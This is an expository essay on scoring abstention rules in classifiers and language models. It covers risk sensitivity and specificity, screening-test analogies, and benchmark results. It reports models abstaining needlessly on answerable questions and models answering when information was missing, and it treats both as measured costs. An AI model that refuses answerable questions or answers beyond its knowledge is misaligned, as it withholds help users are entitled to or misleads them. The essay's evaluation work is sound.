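# Risk specificity and risk sensitivity: measuring whether a model abstains on the right cases

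## Abstention rules and screening tests

An abstention rule is the part of a classifier or language model that decides, case by case, whether to give or withhold its answer. For example, a cheque reader may pass a smudged digit to a clerk, and a chatbot may reply "I don't know" to a question about an obscure treaty. The rule is meant to withhold answers that would have been wrong, but it also withholds some that would have been right. Scoring a rule is mostly counting, but it is easy to count the wrong thing. Medicine had much the same difficulty with screening tests, and its vocabulary has since spread to machine learning.

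### The model and the rule

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes a system that can abstain using two functions. A predictor h takes a case x and produces an answer h(x). A rejector r produces a number for the same case. If the number is above zero, the system outputs h(x); otherwise, it outputs a symbol for "no answer". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same setup for language models. A model f writes a response y to a prompt x, and a refusal function r(x, y) equals 1 when the system abstains and 0 when it returns y. Values between 0 and 1 represent partial abstention, such as when the model says it doesn't know but guesses anyway.

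The simplest abstention rule is a threshold on a confidence score. If the model assigns an answer a confidence of 0.62, the system abstains with a threshold of 0.7 and answers with a threshold of 0.6. The model is the same in both cases, so a score for the model can't also measure the rule.

The line between the two isn't always visible from outside. Some rejectors work as a filter in front of the predictor and turn away cases that look nothing like the training data. Others wait for the predictor's output and read off its confidence. In a third design one model does both jobs and treats "no answer" as one more possible output, which is roughly the situation of a language model that has learned to write "I don't know". Even there the distinction survives, because for any abstention there is a further fact about what the model would have said without it. The would-be answer is the answer the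 model gives, or would have given had it not abstained. (With a filter in front, nobody knows the would-be answer until someone runs the predictor on the rejected cases anyway.)

Wen and colleagues list three reasons for a model to abstain: the query has no good answer as it stands, the model is too unsure of its answer, or a reply would go against human values such as safety or privacy. Checking whether the withheld answer is correct is a natural way to judge abstentions made for the second reason, but it works poorly for the third, because a chatbot that refuses to give out someone's home address may well be withholding an accurate answer.

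Abstention is about as old as machine classification. Chow (1957) worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read printed characters, some of them worn or blurred. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, he treated rejection as a problem in statistical decision theory. A designer could put a weight on each consequence of the machine's decisions and minimise the expected loss, or fix the share of characters that the machine may reject and minimise the errors for that share. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the field to this paper, while Hendrickx and colleagues date it to 1970, with a later paper by Chow and one by Hellman. Character readers were still a test bed when Garris and Wilson (1992), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared two ways of rejecting characters in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel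 Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*. More recent theory often uses the name selective classification.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a model would get 800 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong if it answered them all. Under an abstention rule, it answers 720 of the 800 and abstains on 120 of the 200. Each question falls into one of four cells, according to whether the model's answer would be right and whether the model gives it.

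| | Rule answers | Rule abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be answer right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Would-be answer wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 720 and the 120 are the rule's successes. The 80 in the lower left are errors that reached the user, and the 80 in the upper right are needless abstentions, where the rule withheld a right answer. The two kinds of mistake are equal in number only by coincidence. It is also a coincidence that the model would get 800 questions right and the system answers 800, and these two sets share only 720 questions.

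Three standard quantities come straight from the table:

- The base error rate is the share of all cases on which the would-be answer is wrong: 200 / 1,000 = 20%. It belongs to the model, and the rule has no effect on it.
- Coverage is the share of all cases that the system answers: (720 + 80) / 1,000 = 80%.
- Selective risk is the error rate among the cases that the system answers: 80 / 800 = 10%.

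So the rule has halved the error rate that a user meets, and the system now stays silent on a fifth of the questions.

### Why accuracy cannot score the rule

"Accuracy" could mean at least three things for this system. The model alone has an accuracy of 80%. Of the answers the system gives, 90% are correct. As a share of all questions asked, its correct answers make up 72%.

The first figure ignores the rule. The last one is misleading here because it counts each needless abstention as a loss and gives no credit for the 120 errors that the rule withheld, so a system scores best on it by never abstaining. A rule can raise the 90% figure simply by abstaining more often. If a second rule answered only the 50 questions on which the model is most confident, and all 50 answers were right, accuracy would be 100%, but the system would have withheld 750 right answers. Hendrickx and colleagues make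 the general point that answering nearly everything badly and answering almost nothing well are both inadequate for practical use.

The usual remedy is to report coverage alongside selective risk. This reveals the problem with the second rule, whose coverage is 5%. It also reveals the problem with a rule that abstains on 200 of the 1,000 questions at random. On average, that rule would answer 640 of the questions the model gets right and 160 of those it gets wrong. Its coverage is the same 80%, but its selective risk is 160 / 800 = 20%, no better than the model's without a rule.

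Coverage and selective risk don't show how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong. They fix the left-hand column of the table and the total of the right-hand column, but not how that total splits. Suppose a paper reports only 80% coverage and 10% selective risk on 1,000 questions. If all 200 withheld answers were wrong, the model's base error rate is 28% and the rule never abstained unnecessarily. If all 200 were right, the base error rate is only 8% and the rule withheld a fifth of the answers without preventing any errors. Reporting the base error rate as well would resolve the ambiguity, but calculating it requires knowing what the model would have answered when it abstained.

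One could instead measure the share of decisions that the rule got right, meaning that it answered when the model's answer would be right and abstained when it would be wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues credit this combined measure to Condessa and colleagues. In the example it comes to (720 + 120) / 1,000 = 84%, only four percentage points more than a rule that never abstains, which scores 80% because 80% of the model's answers are right.

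In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose, before attempting a query, between solving it themselves and delegating it to a stronger system. They fine-tuned one of these models, the small open model Qwen3-4B, on explanations from a larger teacher model and tested it on mathematics problems. It chose to solve 82.4% of the queries and could actually solve 81.8%. Although these overall rates nearly matched, only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right.

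Those three percentages are enough to recover the four cells. Per 1,000 queries they come to about:

| | Model attempts | Model delegates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within its ability | 716 | 102 | 818 |
| Beyond its ability | 108 | 74 | 182 |
| Total | 824 | 176 | 1,000 |

The model attempted 108 of the 182 queries that were beyond it, well over half, and delegated 102 that it could have managed. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel in the overall rate, which is why that rate looks so good. It's also a little awkward that a policy of never delegating would have had 81.8% of its decisions right and so beaten the trained model on this measure, without catching a single query beyond its ability. A version that Yang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision, reached 87.8%. (Their test of ability on mathematics is a lenient one: at least one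 right answer in five attempts. A single would-be answer is a stricter standard.)

None of these single figures separates the two kinds of mistake. That requires two numbers, one for each kind of case, which is how epidemiologists score a screening test.

### How a screening test is scored

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms, to find a disease early. To find out how good a test is, researchers give it to a large group and also examine everyone in the group by a method they trust more, called the reference or "gold" standard. Each person has the disease or doesn't, and each test comes back positive or negative, so the results again fall into four cells.

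Oregon State University's *Screening and Diagnostic Testing*, a chapter of an epidemiology textbook, works through an invented example in which a scanner tests for anaemia through the skin of the wrist, with a blood draw as the reference standard.

| | Anaemia | No anaemia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan positive | 101 | 15 | 116 |
| Scan negative | 18 | 866 | 884 |
| Total | 119 | 881 | 1,000 |

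Prevalence is the share of the group that has the disease, here 119 / 1,000 = 11.9%. Sensitivity and specificity each use the counts from one column. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive test in someone who has the disease, 101 / 119 = 84.9%, and specificity is the probability of a negative test in someone who does not, 866 / 881 = 98.3%.

Two more measures use the row totals as denominators. The positive predictive value is the probability that someone with a positive test has the disease, 101 / 116, or about 87%. The negative predictive value is the probability that someone with a negative test does not have it, 866 / 884, or about 98%.

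Sensitivity and positive predictive value have the same numerator, the number of true positives, and people often confuse them. For the wrist scanner, which had 101 true positives, the two values are close, at 84.9% and 87%. They differ more in an example from StatPearls' *Diagnostic Testing Accuracy* (2023), a reference article for clinicians. Of 384 people with a disease, a blood test finds 369, a sensitivity of 96.1%. But the test also comes back positive for 58 healthy people, so only 369 of its 427 positives are real, a positive predictive value of 86.4%. A patient who hears that the test is 96% sensitive and concludes that a positive result is 96% certain has divided by the number of people with the disease instead of the number of positive results.

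Whether to use sensitivity and specificity or predictive values depends on who needs the results. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, argues that sensitivity and specificity mainly describe a test against its reference standard, and that predictive values are more informative in actual screening. Part of the reason is that predictive values change with prevalence, whereas textbooks treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of the test.

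### Where the terms come from

Writers often credit the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" to Jacob Yerushalmy, a biostatistician in the US Tuberculosis Control Division. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, defines sensitivity as the probability of a correct diagnosis in "positive" cases and specificity as the same probability in "negative" ones. But he introduces the pair as "the usual procedure", which suggests he did not coin the terms. Doctors had been assessing the sensitivity and specificity of blood tests for syphilis since the early 1900s. Berkson (1947), in *Cost-Utility as a Measure of the Efficiency of a Test*, also argued that one must judge a test that sorts people into two groups by two numbers rather than a single index, one for the cases it correctly picks out and one for its yield of false positives.

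Most of Yerushalmy's article is about deciding who counts as positive, which has to be settled before either measure can be calculated. He used chest X-rays of some 1,200 people at a Veterans' Administration institution. Each person was X-rayed with four different techniques, and five experts independently read all the films. Among the films made with the technique that most people took as the standard, one expert marked 100 as suggesting tuberculosis and another marked roughly half as many. On his first reading, one of the experts missed 22% of the films that he called positive on a second reading a few months later. Because the reference standard was so unstable, a low sensitivity might be due to either the technique under test or the person reading the films.

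Yerushalmy first dealt with this by majority vote. He counted 61 people as positive because at least three of the five experts had called their standard film positive. He counted a technique as missing one of these cases only if at least three experts called the film made with that technique negative. Each of the other three techniques then missed 10% of the cases, so the apparent differences between them disappeared. He warned against reading this as 90% efficiency, because the standard film could itself be wrong.

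An abstention rule is a test in the same sense, applied to answers instead of people. The hidden condition is whether the model's answer would be right, and the test result is to answer or abstain. Selective risk belongs with the predictive values because its denominator is the 800 questions that the rule answered. The counterparts of sensitivity and specificity group questions by the true condition, so their denominators are the 800 questions that the model would get right and the 200 that it would get wrong.

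## What the two rates measure and why their names mislead

Shen and Kejriwal (2023) named these two rates in *A Formalism and Approach for Improving Robustness of Large Language Models*. Risk specificity is the share of would-be wrong answers that an abstention rule withholds, and risk sensitivity is the share of would-be right answers that it lets through. Both rest on Shen and Kejriwal's definition of a mistake by an abstention rule, which they call composite risk.

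### Composite risk

Shen and Kejriwal use multiple-choice questions. The model gives each option a confidence score. A decision rule, dr, determines whether the system answers (dr = 1) or abstains (dr = 0). A selection rule, sr, picks the option with the highest score, which is the answer the system gives if it doesn't abstain. They write ŷ for the correct answer, which may confuse readers used to statistics, where a hat usually marks an estimate.

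A case has a composite risk of 1 if either of two things happens, and 0 otherwise:

- the rule answers and the selected answer is wrong (dr = 1, sr ≠ ŷ);
- the rule abstains and the selected answer is right (dr = 0, sr = ŷ).

"Risk" here means a mistake that has already happened, whereas an epidemiologist or an insurer would mean the probability of one. Averaged over many cases, it becomes a rate. In the running example, 80 errors reached the user and the rule abstained needlessly 80 times, so composite risk is 160 / 1,000 = 16%. The rule got the other 84% of decisions right.

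The definition presupposes that every question has exactly one right answer. (For questions that may have none, Shen and Kejriwal define a separate quantity, decision risk.)

Earlier work on selective classification defined risk more narrowly, counting only the cases a system answers incorrectly. *Defining and Evaluating Decision and Composite Risk in Language Models* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) presents that older formula as a streamlined version of composite error with the same meaning. That seems wrong, because the older formula leaves out needless abstentions. It gives 80 / 1,000 = 8% on the running example, and it would give a perfect score of zero to a system that never answered.

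Composite risk adds the two kinds of mistake together, so very different rules can get the same score. Suppose another rule abstained on only 40 of the 1,000 questions, all of them ones the model would get wrong. It would let 160 errors through and make no needless abstentions, so its composite risk would also be 16%. The first rule gets that score by stopping 120 errors and giving up 80 right answers. Which rule is better depends on how harmful an error is compared with a needless abstention, so a hospital and a trivia app would probably choose differently.

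### The two formulas

Shen and Kejriwal therefore split composite risk into two conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

risk specificity = P(dr = 0 | sr ≠ ŷ)

risk sensitivity = P(dr = 1 | sr = ŷ)

In the running example, risk specificity is 120 / 200 = 0.60 and risk sensitivity is 720 / 800 = 0.90. (Their third measure, the relative risk ratio, conditions on the rule's decision instead.)

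Composite risk is a weighted sum of the two shortfalls, with the base error rate b supplying the weights:

composite risk = b × (1 − risk specificity) + (1 − b) × (1 − risk sensitivity)

With b = 0.20, this is 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.16, as before. If a better model had a base error rate of 5% and the rule kept the same two rates, composite risk would be 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 11.5%, with 9.5 points of that coming from needless abstention. Without the rule, composite risk is just the base error rate, so a rule with these two rates lowers the first model's composite risk from 20% to 16% but raises the better model's from 5% to 11.5%.

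A low risk specificity means that wrong answers get through. At 0.60, the user receives 40 of every 100 answers that the rule should have stopped. A low risk sensitivity means that the rule withholds a lot of right answers. Neither rate is worth much without the other, since a trivial policy can make either one perfect:

| Rule | Risk sensitivity | Risk specificity | Composite risk |
|---|---|---|---|
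| Always answer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20% |
| Always abstain | 0.00 | 1.00 | 80% |
| Abstain on a random fifth of questions | 0.80 | 0.20 | 32% |
| Abstain on 40 would-be errors only | 1.00 | 0.20 | 16% |
| Running example | 0.90 | 0.60 | 16% |

A rule that abstains at random withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its two scores always add up to 1. Shen and Kejriwal included a coin-flipping rule as a baseline, and as expected, it scored close to 0.5 on both rates on all four of their benchmarks.

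They read low risk specificity as a sign that the system answers too aggressively for its model's accuracy, but a low score can also mean that the system abstains on the wrong questions. The random rule in the table abstains exactly as often as the rule in the running example but catches only a fifth of the errors. Coverage is also needed to tell which fault a low score reflects.

### The names and the screening analogy

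Screening programmes look for something bad, such as anaemia in the wrist-scanner example, where a positive scan sent someone for a closer look. In the natural parallel for an abstention rule, the condition is a wrong answer and the positive result is abstention, which in many systems also sends the case to a person for review. The share of wrong answers that the rule catches would then be its sensitivity, but Shen and Kejriwal call it specificity.

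Their labels fit only if one turns the analogy round, so that the condition is a right answer and the positive result is the decision to give it. The four cells stay the same and only their names change:

| | Condition: wrong answer; positive result: abstain | Condition: right answer; positive result: answer |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 120 errors withheld | 720 right answers given |
| False negatives | 80 errors given | 80 right answers withheld |
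| False positives | 80 right answers withheld | 80 errors given |
| True negatives | 720 right answers given | 120 errors withheld |
| Sensitivity | 120 / 200 = 0.60 | 720 / 800 = 0.90 |
| Specificity | 720 / 800 = 0.90 | 120 / 200 = 0.60 |

The 2024 paper confirms the second reading. In a passage on the trade-off between the two rates, Shen and Kejriwal describe true positives as instances that "can be correctly answered". The same sentence wrongly describes specificity as the system's tendency to accept false positives by mistake, which is one minus the specificity given by their own formula and would be 0.40 in the running example. Shortly afterward, they return to the formula and explain a mean specificity of 0.4 as abstaining on 40% of the questions that the model had got wrong.

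My guess would have been an oversight, but their training method suggests a more ordinary reason for the orientation.

The proposed decision rule is a classifier trained on two kinds of question: ordinary ones, labeled 1, and altered ones with no right answer among the options, labeled 0. Its positive class is therefore "safe to answer", and sensitivity and specificity are defined relative to that class in the usual way.

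This is mathematically valid, because which outcome counts as positive is a convention, and swapping it always swaps sensitivity with specificity. The word "risk" makes the names hard to defend. "Risk sensitivity" sounds like sensitivity to risk, meaning how readily the rule reacts to a question that the model would get wrong. But a system that answers every question, and so never reacts to risk, has a risk sensitivity of 1.

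This misreading can give a very wrong picture of how a system performs. Suppose a doctor sees a risk sensitivity of 0.90 and a risk specificity of 0.60 for the running example and assumes, from habit, that the condition being detected is a wrong answer. The doctor would expect the rule to stop 180 of the 200 errors and withhold 320 of the 800 right answers. The system would then answer 500 questions and get 20 wrong, a selective risk of 4%. The actual system answers 800 questions and gets 80 wrong, a selective risk of 10%.

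The source that Shen and Kejriwal cite for the borrowing supports little more than a general debt to epidemiology. In 2023 they wrote that "similar concerns" in epidemiology had inspired the two metrics, and cited Runyan's *Prevalence, Risk, Sensitivity, and Specificity* (1998), a commentary in *Child Abuse & Neglect* on the epidemiology of child sexual abuse. Its title lists risk, sensitivity and specificity as separate subjects. Shen and Kejriwal don't credit it with either formula or with the choice of a right answer as the positive case. If anything, screening for abuse would suggest the opposite choice, because the condition it looks for is the harm. *Identifying children exposed to maltreatment*, a systematic review, tabulates the false negatives and false positives of screening tools with maltreatment as the condition.

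The names are already in print, so renaming the rates would probably add to the confusion. The simplest remedy is to write the conditional probability beside the name every time, as in "risk specificity, P(abstain | would-be answer wrong) = 0.60", so that readers can ignore the name.

### Similar measures under other names

Other fields have counted the same four cells, or nearly the same ones. Some of their measures match the two rates exactly, while others only appear to.

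**Abstention recall.** The survey by Wen and colleagues organises its metrics for language models around a five-cell confusion matrix. The rows come from human labels, which mark whether the model should answer each question or abstain.

| Human label | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer | N1 | N2 | N3 |
| Should abstain | – | N4 | N5 |

Abstention recall is N5 / (N2 + N4 + N5). It resembles risk specificity because its numerator counts justified abstentions and its denominator adds the wrong answers the model gave. The two differ in how they treat N3, the abstentions on questions that people marked as answerable. Some of these withheld a right answer and others a wrong one, but the matrix counts them together.

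If all 1,000 questions in the running example have right answers, and people label them accordingly, then N1 = 720, N2 = 80, N3 = 200, and the other two cells are empty. Abstention recall is 0 / 80 = 0, even though the rule withheld 120 of the 200 errors, and it would still be 0 if the rule had withheld 199 of them.

The two measures agree only if "should abstain" means that this model would get the question wrong. In that case N1 = 720, N2 = 0, N3 = 80, N4 = 80 and N5 = 120, and abstention recall is 120 / 200 = 0.60. Real test sets often meet this condition only partly. Suppose people mark 100 of the 200 would-be wrong questions as unanswerable, and the rule abstains on 70 of those and on 50 of the other 100. Recall is then 70 / (50 + 30 + 70) = 0.47. It gives no credit for the 50 errors that the rule withheld on answerable questions, which are counted in N3 as excessive caution.

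The survey's closest measure to risk sensitivity is the benign answering rate, (N1 + N2) / (N1 + N2 + N3), which depends on the labels in the same way. It is 0.80 if every question counts as answerable and 0.90 if the labels depend on what the model would have answered. The survey's metrics also differ in which outcome counts as positive. Abstention is the positive outcome in abstention recall, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve measures how well a confidence score detects correct predictions.

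**Type-2 hits and false alarms.** Psychologists who study confidence distinguish a person's judgement about the world from their judgement of whether it was right, which is called a "type 2" judgement. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) sorts type 2 judgements into a table with four cells. A correct response is a hit if confidence is high and a miss if confidence is low. An incorrect response is a false alarm if confidence is high and a correct rejection if confidence is low. *Metacognitive deficits in major depressive disorder*, a recent clinical study, uses the same four cells.

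If we treat high confidence as answering, the type-2 hit rate, P(high confidence | correct), is risk sensitivity. The type-2 false-alarm rate, P(high confidence | incorrect), is 1 minus risk specificity, or 0.40 in the running example. Type-2 analysis also treats a correct response as the signal, so it is a precedent for Shen and Kejriwal's orientation, though it doesn't use the word "risk".

In these experiments the participant normally responds on every trial and then rates the response, so the researchers see every response. *The Efficacy of a Metacognitive Training Program in Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment* comes closer to real abstention. Participants answered each item, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and then decided whether the answer should count towards their score. A counted answer earned a point if it was right and lost a point if it was wrong, while a withheld answer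 left the score unchanged. The researchers still recorded the withheld answers, which are needed to calculate both rates.

Psychology also uses the word "sensitivity" differently. Fleming and Lau use "metacognitive sensitivity" to mean how well someone's confidence separates correct responses from incorrect ones. They distinguish it from metacognitive bias, the tendency to be confident or unconfident across the board. Someone who is confident about everything has a type-2 hit rate of 1 but no metacognitive sensitivity. Fleming and Lau also imagine a participant who rates every trial as low confidence out of shyness but may be perfectly able to tell good responses from bad ones. Similarly, a system with an excellent confidence score has a risk sensitivity of 0 if its threshold is so high that it never answers.

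They add that these measures depend on how good the person is at the task itself. Someone who guesses at random on a two-way choice is right half the time, but only by luck, so introspection can't distinguish the right responses from the wrong ones. An abstention rule has the same limit, so its two rates describe the rule together with a particular model on a particular set of questions.

*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) calls 1 minus selective risk "nonrejected accuracy". In the running example it is 0.90, which equals risk sensitivity only because both denominators happen to be 800. The paper also points out that a rule that rejects all the wrong answers has a nonrejected accuracy of 1, even if it rejects some right answers too. If such a rule rejected 300 of the 800 right answers, its risk sensitivity would be 0.625, compared with 1 if it rejected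 none of them.

The combined measure that gave 84% for the running example is called classification quality in this literature, and it equals 1 minus composite risk. *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015) applies it to labelling the pixels of specialised images and interprets it by comparison with a classifier that never abstains. A system with a classification quality of 0.84 makes as many correct decisions as such a classifier with 84% accuracy. The measure can be used to compare systems that reject different shares of their cases, but it treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad.

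| Measure | What it is a share of | Running example | Relation to the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall (Wen and colleagues) | Justified abstentions, out of those plus all wrong answers given | 0 or 0.60, depending on the labels | Equals risk specificity only if labels follow the would-be answer |
| Benign answering rate (Wen and colleagues) | Answers given, out of questions labelled safe to answer | 0.80 or 0.90, depending on the labels | Equals risk sensitivity on the same condition |
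| Type-2 hit rate (Fleming and Lau) | High-confidence responses, out of correct ones | 0.90 | Risk sensitivity, with confidence in place of answering |
| Type-2 false-alarm rate (Fleming and Lau) | High-confidence responses, out of incorrect ones | 0.40 | 1 minus risk specificity |
| Nonrejected accuracy | Right answers, out of answers given | 0.90 | Different denominator; matches risk sensitivity here by coincidence |
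| Classification quality | Right answers given plus wrong answers withheld, out of all cases | 0.84 | 1 minus composite risk |

### Two unrelated quantities with similar names

In economics, "risk-sensitive" describes someone who cares about the spread of possible outcomes as well as their average. Given a choice between £50 for certain and a coin toss for £100 or nothing, a risk-neutral person is indifferent, because both are worth £50 on average. A risk-averse person takes the £50, and a risk-seeking person takes the toss. Shen and Kejriwal's risk sensitivity is unrelated to this. Their formula contains no payoffs, and a designer who picks an abstention threshold purely to minimise average loss is risk-neutral in the economist's sense, whatever the two rates are.

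The other confusion is more likely in practice, because it arises whenever the model is itself a diagnostic classifier. The classifier then has a sensitivity and specificity to the *disease*, quite apart from the risk sensitivity and risk specificity of its abstention rule. Suppose the 1,000 questions are 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are ill, and an abstention is an inconclusive result. The cells of the running example might divide like this:

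| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, given | 100 | 620 | 720 |
| Right diagnosis, withheld | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong diagnosis, given | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong diagnosis, withheld | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The classifier's sensitivity to the disease now has three possible values. If it had to give a diagnosis every time, it would find 140 of the 200 ill patients, or 70%. If a study drops the inconclusive results, 120 ill patients remain, and the classifier finds 100 of them, or 83%. If the study instead counts inconclusive results as missed cases, the classifier finds 100 of all 200 ill patients, or 50%. A paper that reported only the 83% would leave out the 80 ill patients who received no diagnosis.

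The risk sensitivity is still 720 / 800 = 0.90. It is not any of these, because it pools right diagnoses of "ill" and "healthy". Pooling hides a difference between the two groups. The rule lets through 620 of 660 right diagnoses (94%) among the healthy, but only 100 of 140 (71%) among the ill. The overall rate is close to the rate for healthy patients because they account for most of the right diagnoses.

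## Deciding which cases count as risky

In the running example, the denominator of risk specificity is the 200 would-be wrong answers, and someone has to decide which answers those are. A tester could instead mark the questions that have no right answer, or the requests that a system should refuse regardless of what it knows. These three labels pick out different cases, but the tester calculates the same two shares for each, the share of cases marked "abstain" that the rule withheld and the share of cases marked "answer" that it let through.

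| Case | Would-be answer is wrong | No right answer exists | System should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia | Yes | No | No |
| A user asks how long the train takes and names no destination | Yes, if any definite answer counts as wrong | Yes | No |
| A user asks a hospital chatbot for a neighbour's diagnosis, and the model would give it correctly | No | No | Yes |

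Only the first label depends on the model. If a better model gets the capital right, that case is no longer risky, but no model can answer the train question.

### Questions with no right answer

Shen and Kejriwal call a multiple-choice question ambiguous if none of its options is right, and they define decision risk to cover such questions. A case has a decision risk of 1 if the rule abstains on a question that has a right option, or answers one that has none, and 0 otherwise. Unlike composite risk, decision risk does not depend on which option the model would have picked. If all 1,000 questions in the running example have right answers, all 200 abstentions count as mistakes and decision risk is 20%, while a rule that never abstained would have a decision risk of 0.

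A useful test of decision risk therefore needs some questions with no correct answer, which most multiple-choice benchmarks lack. Shen and Kejriwal create them by altering existing questions in three ways. An invented example of an existing question is the prompt "To stop a cut apple going brown" with the options "brush it with lemon juice" and "brush it with warm milk".

- **Empty prompt:** delete the prompt and keep both options, so that there is nothing left to answer.
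- **Wrong prompt:** keep both options but swap in the prompt of an unrelated item, such as "To loosen a rusty bolt".
- **Right answer removed:** keep the prompt and the milk, and replace the lemon juice with an option from an unrelated item, such as "hang it from the curtain rail".

This method takes little work, because it can be used on any multiple-choice benchmark without labeling the results by hand, but it is crude. An empty prompt is easy to recognize by its length, and Shen and Kejriwal's 2024 paper lists only the other two alterations. An option borrowed from an unrelated item may be nearly as easy to spot. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) compares lists of wrong options from two sources, with "none of the above" as the only correct choice. Models selected it in 93% to 100% of lists made of random options. When the wrong options were the question's own, they selected it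 in 79% to 88% of lists on one dataset, HotpotQA, and in only 7% to 37% on another, ECtHR. A high score on altered questions may mainly reflect how easy the alterations were to spot.

In a preliminary test for the 2024 paper, Shen and Kejriwal let GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, decide for itself whether to respond, and it failed to abstain on 88.7% of the altered questions. Its decision accuracy, which is 1 minus decision risk, was 55.7%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. If half the questions in that test were altered, as in their main experiments, the two figures imply that it answered virtually every unaltered question, so it rarely abstained and almost never did so needlessly.

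That result is now dated, and later tests use far more varied questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have answers that nobody knows, and others rest on a false premise, ask for a subjective judgement, depend on events after the model's training, or leave out part of the context or of what the user wants. For several mathematics and science sets, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question, leaving the model with a question like "How much did she pay in total?" and no prices.

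Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. It is calculated like risk specificity, but with the second label in place of the first. Across the 20 models they tested, recall ranged from near-perfect on a set of known unknowns to near zero on a set of medical questions. Making a model larger had almost no effect on recall. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, although that training had made them better at answering.

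Newer models have the same weakness. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that the models they tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. They also checked whether the models recognised in their written reasoning that something was missing. After reinforcement learning on such questions, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised the gap in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%. So in at least 14 cases out of 100, it noted the missing information and gave a definite answer anyway. Recall alone doesn't show whether a model missed the gap or noticed it and answered anyway, and the two failures presumably need different fixes.

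The meaning of "abstain" is also open to dispute. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses 300 questions about features added to the game Minecraft after the cut-off date of the documents available to the models. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, one model replied that there was no such item and that it would therefore give 0 points, when the correct answer is 4. The paper calls this premise denial and doesn't count it as a correct abstention. Under this rule, 8 of 13 models without documents to consult abstained significantly less often when their "thinking" mode was on, and most of the lost abstentions became premise denials. The finding changes under a lenient rule that counts premise denials as abstentions.

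They also kept some questions that a model could get right by a sensible guess, such as whether the new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools already accept. They think the model should still abstain, because nothing available to it establishes the answer. Under the first label, abstaining is needless whenever the guess would have been right, so the two labels conflict in those cases, though neither seems mistaken.

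### One model under two labels

A test of eight current models shows how much this choice matters. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions on Arctic science, each in two versions. The first version listed the right answer, three wrong ones and an explicit option to abstain. The second replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one.

The models abstained on between 1.5% and 74.1% of the questions whose right answer was missing. ChatGPT Astra had the highest rate, but it also abstained on 63.0% of the questions whose right answer was present, so recall alone overstates how well it chose when to abstain. Its recall (0.741) and the share of questions it answered when the right answer was present (0.370) add up to 1.11, compared with 1 for random abstention. Across the eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by an average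 of only 5.05 percentage points. The rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests in only two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Under the first label, the same behaviour looks a good deal better. Working back from the medians that Wilcox and colleagues report, Astra was right on about 92% of the questions that it chose to answer when the right answer was present. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra answered all of them and was right on about 52%. So a fair number of the abstentions that the benchmark counts as false may have stopped real errors. Suppose that Astra, made to answer everything, would also have been right on 52 questions in every 100. It gave about 34 of those 52 right answers and 3 of the 48 wrong ones:

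| Label | Share withheld of cases marked "abstain" | Share let through of cases marked "answer" |
|---|---|---|
| No right answer among the options | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Would-be answer wrong (assuming 52% right) | 45 / 48 = 0.94 | 34 / 52 = 0.65 |

The second row relies on an assumption that probably underestimates Astra's knowledge. If Astra would have been right more often than Terra, both figures in that row would be lower. The first row is also uncertain, because automated checks produced the questions and labels, and no Arctic scientist reviewed even a sample.

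### Requests that the system should refuse

The third label comes from a policy that forbids a system from discussing a topic, so an abstention is right if the request is about that topic. This label is hard to study with real policies because developers have already trained most models to refuse dangerous requests, and an experimenter can't easily separate the effect of a new technique from that of the earlier training.

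Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, avoided this problem by banning harmless topics. They took 394 concepts from YAGO, a knowledge graph that sorts things into broader and narrower categories, and added 156 combinations such as "books about people". For each concept, they used one of five techniques to make a model abstain, then asked it questions about that concept and related ones. If the banned concept is rivers, the model should also refuse questions about the Nile, a descendant in the graph. It should still answer questions about oceans, a sibling, and about bodies of water in general, an ancestor.

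They report three shares:

- the abstention rate, the share of questions about the banned concept that the model refuses;
- generalisation, the share of questions about its descendants that the model refuses;
- specificity, the share of questions about its siblings and ancestors that the model does *not* refuse.

This study uses "specificity" in its ordinary medical sense, with a refusal as the positive result. It therefore corresponds in form to Shen and Kejriwal's risk *sensitivity*, while their risk specificity corresponds to the abstention rate. The denominator for specificity includes only acceptable requests closely related to the banned topic. In everyday use, most requests would be about other topics, so the share of all acceptable requests that get through would probably be higher.

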